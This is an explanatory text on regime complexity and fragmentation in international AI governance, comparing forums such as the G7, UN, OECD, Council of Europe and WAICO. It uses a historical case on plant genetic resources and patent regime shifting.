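# Regime complexity and fragmentation across international AI forums

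## What is a regime complex, and when is governance fragmented?

Four high-level international meetings discussed artificial intelligence (AI) between 15 June and 20 July 2026: the summit of the G7 group of advanced economies in Évian; the first United Nations (UN) Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva; the AI for Good summit of the UN's telecommunications agency, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), also in Geneva; and a conference in Shanghai hosted by the Chinese government. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists several more gatherings in the same weeks, including a US-led summit on supply chains for chips and minerals.

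The agendas of these meetings partly overlap. At Évian, G7 leaders called for age-appropriate AI systems for young users. Three weeks later in Geneva, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a separate AI Child Safety Pledge. If the two conflicted, nobody would have the authority to tell governments which one to follow. Political scientists have studied arrangements like this for two decades, mostly in trade, security and the environment, and scholars of AI governance have adopted their terms.

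### Regimes and regime complexes

A regime consists of the rules, norms and decision procedures that states accept for one area of policy. This usage goes back to the political scientist Stephen Krasner, whose 1983 definition also includes unwritten principles, as long as expectations converge on them. A regime is different from an organization. For example, the World Trade Organization (WTO) is an organization, with staff and a building, that administers the commitments making up the trade regime. The term "institution" covers both regimes and organizations.

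Researchers long studied international regimes one at a time, as if each had been negotiated with no earlier rules in place. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004), Raustiala and Victor argued that international rules had become too dense for this approach. They defined a regime complex as an "array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area". They studied the ownership of seeds and other plant material and found five separate sets of international rules, each with its own forum and participants. An agreement in one forum did not automatically extend to the others or clearly override them.

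Raustiala and Victor had legal agreements in mind, but much of what governments have produced on AI is less formal: declarations, voluntary codes and summit statements. Alter and Raustiala (2018), in *The Rise of International Regime Complexity*, use a broader definition that covers these. They require only that more than one institution, public or private, can plausibly claim authority over an issue, whether or not the claim rests on a treaty. Geith (2026), in *The AI governance regime complex*, cautiously applies the idea to AI, describing a set of young and partly overlapping arrangements that resembles a regime complex.

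Institutions in a complex can stand in different relations to each other. Alter and Meunier, in *The Politics of International Regime Complexity* (2009), distinguish three:

- Nested institutions sit one inside another, like Russian dolls. The UN Global Dialogue sits inside the General Assembly, which created it.
- Overlapping institutions have authority over the same issue, and none is subordinate to another. The Global Dialogue and the G7 overlap on child safety.
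- Parallel institutions have no direct overlap in substance. The US-led supply-chain initiative and the ITU's work on AI benchmarks are close to this.

Alter and Meunier themselves doubt that this classification matters much. International law sets no default ranking among treaties, so nested bodies may behave much like overlapping ones. How governments use their choice between bodies matters more.

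That missing ranking is central to the concept. National law also has conflicting rules, but a court, a legislature or ultimately an election can settle which one prevails. International law has several competing claims to supremacy. Article 103 of the UN Charter places the Charter above other treaties. The doctrine of jus cogens holds that certain legal principles override everything else. The European Union's Court of Justice puts EU law and human rights obligations above conflicting international law. These claims cannot all prevail, and Alter and Raustiala point out that all three conflicted in the Kadi case before the EU's courts.

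Conflicting rules do more damage the more governments disagree about what they want. Alter and Meunier observe that when governments want similar things, their lawyers draft agreements that remove the conflict, and the confusion soon passes. When governments want different things, some block any clarification, and each then follows the rule or interpretation it prefers. On this account, overlap between AI bodies should matter mainly where the major powers disagree.

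### Fragmentation as a matter of degree

A regime complex is a set of institutions that one can list, though people often use "fragmentation" as a synonym for it. Fragmentation is the degree to which governance of one area is spread over separate institutions. *Governance Fragmentation* (Biermann, van Driel and colleagues, 2020) places two hypothetical cases at the ends of the scale: an area with no institutions, and one in which every treaty and organization has merged into a single whole.

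In *The Fragmentation of Global Governance Architectures*, Biermann, Pattberg and colleagues (2009) count governance as fully integrated only if all the countries that matter are subject to the same rules, take part in the same decisions and share a core of commitments. Even the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, with 193 parties, fell short when they wrote because the United States and Somalia had not ratified it.

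Biermann and his co-authors use "fragmented" neutrally, since a fragmented area may be well or badly governed. They also warn that a wider area will nearly always appear more fragmented. For AI, a count that includes schools, jobs, weapons and data centres will make governance look far more fragmented than a count limited to the dangers of the most capable systems, so the two should not be used interchangeably.

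To compare cases, the 2009 article sorts fragmentation into three types by three criteria.

| Criterion | Synergistic | Cooperative | Conflictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties between institutions | One core institution, with the others closely tied to it | Core institutions, with the others loosely tied to them | Separate and largely unrelated institutions |
| Core norms | Integrated | Not in conflict | In conflict |
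| Position of the main actors | All support the same institutions | Some stay outside but still cooperate | Major actors support different institutions |

Ozone protection is an example of synergistic fragmentation. The 1987 Montreal Protocol acquired four amendments, and not every state ratified each of them, so membership formed something like five concentric circles, but one framework governed them all. Climate policy in 2009 was cooperative because, although the United States had stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the UN climate convention held the field together enough to prevent open conflict. The governance of plant genetic resources was conflictive because one treaty affirmed states' rights over biological material while another strengthened private patents. Biermann, van Driel and colleagues reviewed a decade of case studies and found many cooperative and conflictive cases but very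 few synergistic ones.

Fragmentation can also be classified more simply, by what the overlap does in practice. It is complementary when overlapping institutions divide the work or reinforce one another, and chaotic when they don't coordinate and so duplicate, contradict or undercut one another. Synergistic fragmentation is normally complementary, conflictive fragmentation is often chaotic, and cooperative fragmentation is somewhere in between, mostly on the complementary side.

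The three types match the blunter pair only loosely because they describe structure and norms, while the pair describes results. Suppose two organizations each asked AI developers to fill in nearly the same safety questionnaire. Their norms would be compatible, which suggests the cooperative type, but the duplicated effort would still be chaotic. Conversely, two blocs with opposed norms might each keep to their own members and rarely interfere with each other, which would be conflictive without much chaos.

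A single field can also fit several types at once. Biermann, van Driel and colleagues cite research on forests in which institutions agreed on the vague norm of sustainability but disagreed about concrete matters, such as the role of civil society in achieving it. AI governance seems similar. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, which found apparent agreement on a few principles but wide disagreement about what they meant. Classifying AI governance by its headline principles would probably make it look more harmonious than it is.

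### Hierarchy and the division of tasks

In *Hierarchy and Differentiation in International Regime Complexes*, Henning and Pratt (2021) use two dimensions to try to explain why some regime complexes work better than others. Hierarchy is the extent to which institutions recognize another institution's right to make definitive rules or decisions. Differentiation is the extent to which institutions perform different functions, by subject or by region. Both vary continuously.

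| | Different tasks | Similar tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hierarchy** | Financial regulation: more than twenty specialized standard-setters, with the Financial Stability Board as the leading body | Peacekeeping: the UN above thirteen regional organizations that run similar missions |
| **No hierarchy** | Climate change: many narrow initiatives beside the UN convention, which does not direct them | Biodiversity: treaties on conservation, trade and plant material with overlapping mandates |

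The upper row conflicts with the original definition of a regime complex, which includes the absence of hierarchy. Alter and Raustiala defend that definition, arguing that any claim to legal supremacy remains open to challenge. Henning and Pratt accept the point about law but note that institutions give way to each other in practice. For instance, the UN Security Council has accepted counterterrorism rules from the Financial Action Task Force, which does not legally outrank it. Pratt (2018), in *Deference and Hierarchy in International Regime Complexes*, calls this deference and argues that it can reduce conflicts between rules. A complex can therefore have a working order of precedence even without an agreed hierarchy.

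Hierarchy discourages conflicting rules, and differentiation means that a government that dislikes one forum can't find another that does the same job. Henning and Pratt therefore expect states to adjust their policies most where both are high, less where only one is high, and least where both are low. But when bargaining stalls in a dominant institution, progress in the whole area can stall too, and specialized bodies without competitors may gradually diverge from what their member states want.

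The corner examples illustrate this theory more than they test it. For example, Henning and Pratt take the rapid loss of species as a sign that the biodiversity complex only weakly disciplines states, but species disappear for many reasons, and better-organized treaties might not have saved them.

AI appears to belong in the lower right-hand corner. Guey and colleagues report that Geith and co-authors coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions in 2025 and found the field non-hierarchical and only weakly differentiated by function. This is surprising given the argument in *Hybrid institutional complexes in global governance* that complexes with many kinds of institution, including informal ones, tend to develop a clearer division of tasks and more informal hierarchy. AI governance may be too young to have developed these features.

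AI bodies with similar tasks can differ sharply in whom they admit. Among the fifteen instruments and institutions that Guey and colleagues coded, some screen members for shared values, others are regional, and a few are open to every state. A government can substitute one forum for another only if it can join both, so it may have fewer options than there are bodies.

### What states and organizations do in a regime complex

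Forum shopping means choosing the existing forum expected to give the most favourable result on a particular matter. Alter and Meunier give the example of some governments picking the foreign election monitors they thought most likely to approve the vote. They also cite the trade scholar Christina Davis, who warns that real opportunities to shop may be rarer than the literature assumes.

Regime shifting is a more ambitious strategy of moving an issue from one institution to another to change the rules that govern it over time. After setbacks on patents in the WTO, developing countries encouraged the World Health Organization to speak up for public health, then used its statements to seek exceptions in the WTO. A state may also deliberately create a contradictory rule in a second forum to give itself more freedom to choose between the two. Alter and Meunier call this strategic inconsistency.

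When no existing forum is suitable, dissatisfied states can create a new institution to challenge the rules or membership of existing ones. This is called competitive regime creation. Guey and colleagues interpret China's proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization as an example. Tanner and colleagues count 29 countries that signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026.

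Organizations have their own interests, and turf competition is rivalry between them over mandates, money and attention in the same area. In election monitoring, for example, monitors competing for visibility crowded into capital cities, where the journalists were, and covered the countryside thinly. But Alter and Meunier add that this rivalry also brought in more monitors and more money.

In orchestration, an organization that lacks the authority to command others steers them through willing intermediaries, which it supports and coordinates. At a closed-door discussion in July 2026 that Tanner and colleagues summarize, one speaker saw this as the UN's most plausible role in AI and compared the UN to an orchestra conductor.

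### Frontier AI and frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The systems that qualify change as AI improves, and governments do not always decide publicly which ones do. For example, a US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models".

Frontier risk is severe harm that such systems could cause through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. Misuse includes help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The definition excludes many topics that international AI forums discuss, such as unequal access to computing power and the effect of AI on jobs. It is similar to categories already in international use. Tanner and colleagues report that the international AI safety reports sort dangers into misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, and that Chinese AI law uses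 the same categories. Governments that share a list of dangers may still disagree about how likely each one is. Participants in the July discussion were divided over whether Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously before they saw evidence of AI with human-level general ability.

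## Which international bodies deal with AI, and how much do they overlap?

At least twelve international bodies or processes deal with AI in general, and most of their main AI texts and meetings date from 2019 or later. Some have staff and budgets, while others consist of a recurring meeting and a declaration. The last column of the table gives key dates in each body's work on AI, such as the adoption of a text or a first summit, though preparation often began earlier.

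| Body | Members | Legal force | Main task in AI | Key dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly (resolutions, Global Dialogue, scientific panel) | 193 states; 40 experts on the panel | Non-binding | Debate among all states; regular scientific assessment | 2024 (first general AI resolution); panel and dialogue created 2025 |
| ITU | 194 states | Voluntary technical standards | Standards, benchmarks, AI for Good summit | 2017 |
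| UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency | 193 states adopted its AI text | Non-binding recommendation | Ethics of AI | Recommendation adopted 2021 |
| OECD, with the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) | 38 states; 47 adherents to its AI principles (2024) | Non-binding recommendation | Principles, definitions, policy data | 2019; GPAI launched 2020 |
| G7 | 7 states | Voluntary code for AI developers | Hiroshima Process on advanced AI | 2016; Hiroshima Process 2023 |
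| G20 | 19 states, the EU and the African Union | Political statements | Principles drawn from the OECD's | 2019 |
| BRICS group of emerging economies | 10 states in 2025, or 11 with Saudi Arabia, whose status was unclear | Political statement | Common position on AI governance | 2025 |
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories (June 2026) | Binding on its parties once in force | Human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Committee on AI 2019; convention opened for signature 2024 |
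| AI summits (Bletchley, Seoul, Paris, New Delhi) | No fixed list; 28 countries at Bletchley, over 60 in Paris | Declarations and company pledges | At first frontier risk, later AI more broadly | 2023 |
| Network of government AI safety institutes | 9 states and the EU at its launch | None | Shared methods for testing AI systems | 2024 |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 29 states signed its founding agreement | Agreement to set up an organization | Development, access and cooperation | Proposed 2025, signed 2026 |
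| US–China talks | 2 states | Political understandings | Risks of AI, including in nuclear command | 2024 |

Very little in the third column is legally binding. Most of these texts are soft law, meaning that governments promise to follow them but no court enforces the promise. Some of the bodies are temporary. The General Assembly gave its scientific panel three years, and Tanner and colleagues report that the Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

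Several bodies have more than one list of members. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, counts 54 states and the EU in the Friends Group of the G7's Hiroshima Process, including Kenya, Vietnam and Argentina. The OECD's 47 adherents include Brazil and Ukraine, which are not OECD members. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, a forerunner of WAICO, drew about 40 states to its workshops, but China never published the full list. The list of endorsers also changes from one summit to the next. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed the Bletchley declaration in 2023 but refused to endorse the Paris statement in 2025, while China endorsed both.

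The table leaves out regional and military bodies, which would make it much longer. The African Union has had a continental AI strategy since 2024, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN has a guide on AI ethics, and 17 Latin American and Caribbean states take part in a working group on the same subject. The EU's AI Act is binding law, but only the EU's members made it. About 80 countries sent delegations to the conferences on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, and Natorski reports that 58 states had endorsed a separate US-led declaration on military AI by the end of 2024. Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit.

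### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states, is separate from the EU. Its convention is the first international treaty meant to bind governments on the use of AI. Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists the ten parties that signed at the opening in Vilnius in September 2024: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Norway, Moldova, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel, the United States and the EU. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025. Albania's signature on 15 June 2026 brought the total to 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026).

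In mid-June 2026, the one AI treaty in the table was not yet binding on anyone. Signing a treaty shows an intention to join, but the obligations begin only after ratification and entry into force. This treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, followed by a three-month waiting period. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three because the EU is not a member state of the Council. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records Albania's signature and the EU's ratification, but no date of entry into force for the EU.

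### Measuring the field

Estimates of the field's size differ because researchers count different things. Natorski quotes a UN advisory body that in 2024 referred to hundreds of guides, frameworks and sets of principles, many of them from companies. Johannes Geith, Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg instead coded more than a hundred institutions in *The Emerging Regime Complex for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Guey and colleagues chose only fifteen instruments and institutions. Each had to be international or transnational, contain at least one explicit commitment on AI governance, and be among the most prominent of its kind. Prominence is a matter of judgement, and a sample chosen this way suits a comparison of well-known bodies but can't show how many bodies exist.

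Until recently nobody had measured the field systematically. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observed that political scientists had paid more attention to applications of AI than to the emerging international rules. Geith, in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, a conference paper, proposed to track AI institutions from 2015 to 2024 on four dimensions. In research on regime complexes these have roughly the following meanings:

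- Scale is the number of institutions.
- Diversity is how much they differ in kind, for example whether they are treaties, informal clubs or private standard-setters.
- Density is how much their members and mandates overlap.
- Hierarchy, as before, is how far some institutions accept the authority of others.

According to Guey and colleagues, the 2025 study by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg found that the institutions have no hierarchy, have a weak division of tasks, and cluster in Europe. The table of twelve bodies fits the finding about tasks fairly well, since the OECD, UNESCO, the G20, the G7 and the Council of Europe have each produced general AI principles. Duplication is less obvious in technical work, where the ITU writes standards and the safety institutes compare testing methods.

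The clustering in Europe may have weakened slightly since the study, which ended before the newest bodies appeared, and WAICO will probably be based in Shanghai. But a few additions can't change a total of more than a hundred by much. The count also gives every institution equal weight, so the General Assembly counts the same as a minor expert group.

Some bodies can matter more than others even without a hierarchy. Around 2021, the OECD seemed to be becoming the center of the field. The G20 had endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's in 2019, extending them to China and Russia, which are not OECD members. GPAI, a partnership that Canada and France had promoted, adhered to the same principles, and the OECD hosted its secretariat. GPAI grew from 14 states and the EU to 29 members, but Natorski describes it as strained by French and Canadian dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate.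 In 2024, its members decided to integrate its work more fully into the OECD's.

The OECD has kept some of that position. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) summarizes an April 2026 discussion whose participants placed the OECD's principles and its definition of AI among the closest things to a universal reference point. The discussion also covered a draft report that sorts policy instruments into layers, from abstract to concrete. The report identifies eight layers in 2020 and 15 in 2025. This suggests growing variety, but the number depends on how the layers are divided, and the organizers asked which ones to add or merge.

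States have mostly added AI to the agendas of organizations they already had. In early 2021, the only prominent new bodies that governments had founded for AI were GPAI and the AI Partnership for Defense, a US-led group of allies. Natorski's later list has 17 initiatives, of which 11 belong to existing frameworks and six are new, including the AI summits and the Chinese initiative of 2023. Five of the 11 existing frameworks are closed to outsiders, mostly because they are regional, compared with only one of the six new initiatives, the defense partnership.

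However, researchers disagree on what "open" means. Natorski counts the Hiroshima Process and the AI summits as open because states outside the founding group could join later. Guey and colleagues classify the Hiroshima Process as screening members for shared values, and the Bletchley summit as a club. Both descriptions are defensible. The Hiroshima Process was open to Kenya, which joined its Friends Group, but the G7 seems very unlikely to welcome Russia on the same terms.

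Guey and colleagues also try to measure what the bodies stand for. They score each text at 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and then compute:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

The EU AI Act scores −2, GPAI −1, the UN dialogue and panel 0, the UNESCO recommendation +1 and WAICO's proposed design +2. In this sample, the bodies that screen members for shared values are also the ones that lean towards rights and safety. However, the scale adds three principles and subtracts two, so a text that fully stressed all five would score +1, the same as UNESCO. Zero is therefore not neutral, and small differences near the middle mean little. The gap between GPAI and WAICO is large enough to be meaningful despite this imbalance, but it depends on codings that the researchers had not yet checked for reliability with independent coders.

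Natorski argues that states take the decisions at each stage, even though companies, experts and campaign groups attend many of these forums. Governments set the agenda, as when Japan, Italy and Canada brought AI into the G7 during their presidencies. They also negotiate the final text. In the Council of Europe, the United States asked for the most sensitive talks to be held in private, and outside observers had to leave. Implementation stays with governments too, and at Seoul the companies signed a pledge separate from the states' declarations. If this is right, the overlap between lists of member states is a reasonable place to start.

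### Shared members: a worked example

Two simple ratios describe how far the memberships of two bodies, A and B, overlap. The first, known as the Jaccard index, divides the members they share by all the members that belong to at least one of them:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The second, the overlap coefficient, divides the shared members by the membership of the smaller body:

C = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

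J and C both range from 0, when the two bodies share no members, to 1. J reaches 1 only if the membership lists are identical, while C reaches 1 whenever every member of the smaller body also belongs to the larger one.

The example below uses three pairs and counts only states, leaving out the EU and the African Union as members in their own right.

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. All seven are among the OECD's 38 members.

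By June 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. The 20 states included four G7 members (Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The other three, France, Germany and Italy, had not signed separately from the EU. Together, the G7 and the convention's signatories include 23 different states (7 + 20 − 4).

**BRICS and G20.** The ten BRICS states are Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. The 19 G20 states are the G7 plus Argentina, Australia, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea and Turkey. Six states (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and Indonesia) belong to both groups, which together include 23 states.

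| Pair | Shared | All members | J (shared ÷ all) | C (shared ÷ smaller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 and OECD | 7 | 38 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| G7 and convention signatories | 4 | 23 | 0.17 | 0.57 |
| BRICS and G20 | 6 | 23 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

Measured by J, the G7 seems to overlap with the OECD about as much as with the convention. C separates the two cases because the G7 lies entirely inside the OECD but only partly inside the group of signatories. J does not show this difference because it can never exceed the size of the smaller body divided by the size of the larger. For the G7 and the OECD, that ceiling is 7/38, or 0.18, and J reaches it. For the G7 and the convention, the ceiling is 7/20, or 0.35, and J is half of that. A low J with a C of 1 therefore indicates that one body lies inside a much larger one, while a middling C indicates partial overlap.

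The results depend a good deal on how one counts the EU. Agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states, so one could count all 27 as covered by its signature. The list then grows to about 47 states and includes France, Germany and Italy. J falls slightly, to 0.15, but C rises to 1, so the change in counting alone turns a partial overlap into nesting. Counting Saudi Arabia as a BRICS member makes less difference. It changes the last row to 0.30 and 0.64, which is still partial overlap.

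C also has a weakness. Every state in these examples belongs to the UN, so C is 1 when any of these groups is paired with the General Assembly, which doesn't show how they relate. The ratios work best for bodies of similar size. Guey and colleagues predict little overlap between WAICO and GPAI. That pair would make a fair test, since 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement and GPAI had 29 members before its integration into the OECD.

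### What membership counts miss

All G7 states belong to the OECD, but the OECD did not create the G7 and can't give it instructions. This nesting of memberships is weaker than the kind Alter and Meunier describe, in which one institution is part of another.

Shared members also don't imply shared tasks. The ITU and UNESCO have almost the same member states, so both ratios would be close to 1, but the ITU mainly writes technical standards and UNESCO has produced a text on ethics. Two bodies with no members in common could still be writing competing rules for the same AI developers. Finding duplication would require comparing mandates and actual work as well as membership lists.

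Membership counts also don't measure influence. The OECD's principles reached China through the G20, but the figures for shared membership would have been the same if the G20 had ignored them. France and Canada had far more say in GPAI than their share of its 29 members suggests. Similarly, a list of signatories to the Council of Europe convention doesn't distinguish the EU, which has ratified it, from governments that have only signed it.

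Conflict can be just as invisible, because it often occurs within a single body. In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI, and both passed without a vote. Natorski found that European and other developed countries were prominent among the first sponsors of the American resolution, while developing countries were prominent among the first sponsors of the Chinese one. A separate Group of Friends then formed around each resolution. The United States and Morocco led one, with around 70 countries, and China and Zambia led the other, with around 80.

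## What happened when treaties on seeds and patents overlapped?

Raustiala and Victor developed the idea of a regime complex from a long dispute over who owns plant genes. They distinguish "raw" genetic resources, such as a wild rainforest flower, from "worked" ones, such as a drug derived from that flower or a crop variety bred by a company. For most of history, governments treated both as the common heritage of mankind. A farmer could own a plant, but nobody owned its genes, and anyone could take a few seeds and breed from them.

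By the late 1990s, states controlled the raw material inside their borders, and companies could claim patents or similar rights over what they made from it. Raustiala and Victor explain this with the economist Harold Demsetz's argument that people press for property rights once a resource is valuable enough to justify the effort. Commercial seed companies started pressing for them in the 1920s. In the 1970s, genetic engineering greatly increased what a company could make from a plant's genes, and in 1980 the US Supreme Court allowed a patent on genetically engineered bacteria. American companies then wanted the same protection abroad.

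Rising value explains the demand for property rights, but not why the rules were so uneven. The five sets of rules came from separate institutions, each with its own dominant group.

| Institution | Main rule | Dominant group |
|---|---|---|
| UPOV, the convention on new plant varieties (1961, amended 1978 and 1991) | Breeders can stop others from copying a new variety, but not from breeding with it | Plant breeders |
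| Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) of the UN | 1983 undertaking: all plant genetic resources are common heritage; 1991 annex: states have sovereign rights over theirs | Agriculture ministries |
| CGIAR, a network of crop research centres | Samples in its gene banks are open to all | Crop researchers |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | States control access to their genetic resources, and users must share the benefits fairly | Environment ministries |
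| TRIPS, the WTO agreement on intellectual property (1994) | Countries must protect plant varieties by patents or by an effective system of their own design | Trade negotiators and patent lawyers |

The two FAO entries contradict each other because developing countries changed their minds. They were paying for commercial varieties bred partly from their own plants, so they promoted the 1983 undertaking, which declared those varieties common heritage too. The undertaking was not legally binding, eight industrialized countries entered reservations, and little changed in practice. Within a few years, developing countries believed that their forests held genes worth a lot of money. In 1991 the drug company Merck made a deal with a Costa Rican institute for the right to search the rainforest for such genes, and many governments hoped for similar contracts. After the rules had changed, economic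 studies suggested that developing countries had considerably overestimated the value of these genes.

States from both hemispheres have taken each side of the argument between open access and strong property rights. For this reason, Kennedy (2006), in *International Conflicts over Plant Genetic Resources*, warns against reading this history as rich countries taking and poor countries resisting.

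### The gene banks and the biodiversity convention

The new property rules caused immediate trouble for seed collections. CGIAR's gene banks worked on the old principle that anyone could have a sample, but the 1992 biodiversity convention entitled states to control access to their genetic resources and ask for a share of the benefits.

CGIAR could ignore the convention, but this infuriated the governments that wanted payment. It could also split its collections, keeping samples from before 1992 open and restricting later ones, but this proved expensive. Splitting also made little sense for modern crops, because breeders combine dozens of strains and could hardly work out how much each country's sample had contributed. Many people who worked with poor farmers thought sharing profits was a mistake for staple crops, which earned little profit, and feared that the rules would slow the breeding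 of better varieties.

After about a decade of experiment and argument, governments adopted an FAO treaty in 2001 that placed 35 food crops and 29 feed crops in a shared pool. Companies that sell products made with material from the pool must pay part of their profits into a conservation fund meant to help farmers in particular. The treaty partly restored the principle of common heritage for these 64 crops, within a system otherwise based on ownership.

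The argument over who benefits from seeds continues inside the treaty that was supposed to end it. In Lima in November 2025, after 12 years of negotiations, the treaty's members failed to agree on changes to the pool, according to a conference report by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), *11th Session of the ITPGRFA Governing Body* (2025). Ramakrishnan and Fernandez Pradel (2025) write in *Seed Treaty* that developing countries rejected a last-minute compromise because it favoured developed ones, though both authors write for the Third World Network, a campaign group that sides with the developing countries.

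### Four conjectures

Raustiala and Victor used this history to illustrate four conjectures about how regime complexes develop.

Scholars of these treaties expected new rules to start from old ones. When the TRIPS negotiators turned to plants in the late 1980s, industrialized countries already had breeders' rights in their laws, and opponents of those rights could point to the 1983 undertaking. The negotiators could not agree on one system and could not hold up the rest of the trade talks, so they let each country choose between patents and a system of its own, and promised a review after four years. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol on ozone also disagreed, but they had no earlier rules on ozone-depleting chemicals to work around, and they produced precise limits and timetables.

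This is only one comparison, and the two negotiations differed in many other ways. The old rules also did not prevent the principle of common heritage from giving way to nearly its opposite. Raustiala and Victor accept this, and claim only that earlier rules shaped particular later rules.

They also expected states to look for favourable forums. Developing countries took their case for common heritage to the FAO, which was open to all states and which they dominated. The United States, with some support from Europe, raised patents in the trade talks, where it could offer access to its market in return. Developing countries then used the biodiversity negotiations to seek what they had failed to get in TRIPS.

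The biodiversity convention and the WTO have broadly the same member states, so they would look nearly identical by the shared-membership ratios used above for AI bodies. Yet they produced diverging rules on intellectual property. Governments sent environment ministers to the convention and trade ministers to the WTO, and campaign groups could take part in the convention but had little access to the WTO. A government can therefore contradict itself across two forums without anyone in it having planned to.

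The third conjecture was that legal inconsistencies would build up at the "joints" between regimes and then set the agenda for further talks. The FAO dealt fairly quickly with contradictions inside its own undertaking by reinterpreting it in 1989 and 1991, but contradictions between the FAO, the biodiversity convention and TRIPS lasted longer and eventually required a new treaty.

Negotiators tried to prevent such conflicts with savings clauses, provisions meant to protect the rules of another agreement. According to *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010), the preamble of the 2001 seed treaty states that nothing in the treaty changes its parties' obligations under other agreements, but also that this is not intended to create a hierarchy between the treaty and those agreements. Each side could therefore cite the statement that supported its position.

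Some inconsistencies were deliberate. The drafters of the biodiversity convention chose language that lawyers could read as placing patents below environmental and development goals. Rosendal's *Impacts of Overlapping International Regimes* finds that the convention and TRIPS diverge in both their norms and their detailed regulations, and argues that this may make the convention less effective.

Finally, Raustiala and Victor expected states to write vague rules and settle their meaning through implementation. The gene banks are their best example, since governments wrote the 2001 treaty only after the easier solutions had failed in practice. TRIPS is a less encouraging example, because its review of plant protection was due to start in 1998 but had barely begun by the end of 2003. In 2006, Kennedy still listed the relation between that part of TRIPS and the biodiversity convention as unresolved.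 Vague wording lets governments learn from experience but also put off the decision indefinitely.

The outcome also depended on the type of forum. Large negotiations with a public deadline, such as the trade round or the 1992 Rio summit, usually reached an agreement even when governments disagreed about plants. Negotiators used broad language, and the conflicts came later. The FAO's specialized talks could move quickly once the main parties shared an interest, but were largely inactive in the 1990s, when they did not.

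In 2004, Raustiala and Victor predicted that supporters of traditional knowledge, such as a community's understanding of medicinal plants, would seek new rules in the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) to challenge the existing ones. A treaty that WIPO's members adopted in May 2024 fits this prediction quite well. According to WIPO, the treaty requires patent applicants to disclose the country of origin of the genetic resources on which an invention is based, or the community that supplied the knowledge. However, talks had already begun in 2001, so the prediction was not very risky, and a duty to disclose is much weaker than a duty to pay. The treaty needs 15 ratifications or accessions to take effect. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Intellectual Property, Genetic Resources and Associated Traditional Knowledge* lists four by July 2026, from Malawi, Uganda, Albania and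 Peru.

Raustiala and Victor drew all four conjectures from the same case they use to illustrate them, so the case is a weak test. They did not claim to have a full theory. In *When Cooperation Fails*, Raustiala (2010) recalls that the two had expected scholars to find many other regime complexes, and discusses genetically modified food as one.

### Regime shifting over patents

Moving patents into trade law was a change of regime. Developing countries had argued that intellectual property belonged in WIPO. The United States preferred the trade talks, where it could bargain with market access and the resulting rules would have a strong system for settling disputes. Sell (2010), in *The rise and rule of a trade-based strategy*, describes the domestic changes that TRIPS required as profound and costly.

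In 2004, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer called this response "regime shifting." In his account, as Shaffer and Pollack summarize it, developing countries and allied campaign groups took patent questions to bodies dealing with biodiversity, plant genetic resources, public health and human rights, whose mandates suited them better than the WTO's. Much of what they obtained there was soft law, such as resolutions and guidelines. It could not override TRIPS, but they could cite it when arguing over what TRIPS meant or trying to renegotiate it.

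A dispute over medicines shows how this worked. South Africa passed a law allowing parallel imports, which are patented drugs bought in a country where the company sells them for less. In 1998, American drug companies challenged the law in South African courts with political support from their government. In January 1999, the executive board of the World Health Organization (WHO) backed a drug strategy that called on governments to put public health first in pharmaceutical policy. American pressure softened the final resolution, but South African officials quickly cited the strategy in their defence. The companies withdrew their case in 2001 and paid all the costs, and the United States never brought a complaint to the WTO.

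Brazil's case was similar. The United States had filed a WTO complaint about Brazilian patent law. In April 2001, the UN Commission on Human Rights passed a resolution, sponsored by Brazil, that called on states to promote access to AIDS drugs. Fifty-two of the commission's 53 members endorsed Brazil's AIDS policy. The United States suspended its complaint indefinitely in June. Brazil then bargained down the prices of several drugs by threatening to issue compulsory licences, which let a manufacturer produce a patented drug without the owner's consent. In 2005 it was close to a deal that would cut the price of one AIDS drug from $1.17 to 63 cents a pill.

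It is hard to know how much the soft law contributed. The resolutions probably helped by giving both governments an official text to cite, but the companies might have retreated anyway, since suing a government over AIDS drugs was terrible publicity and campaigners had put them under intense pressure.

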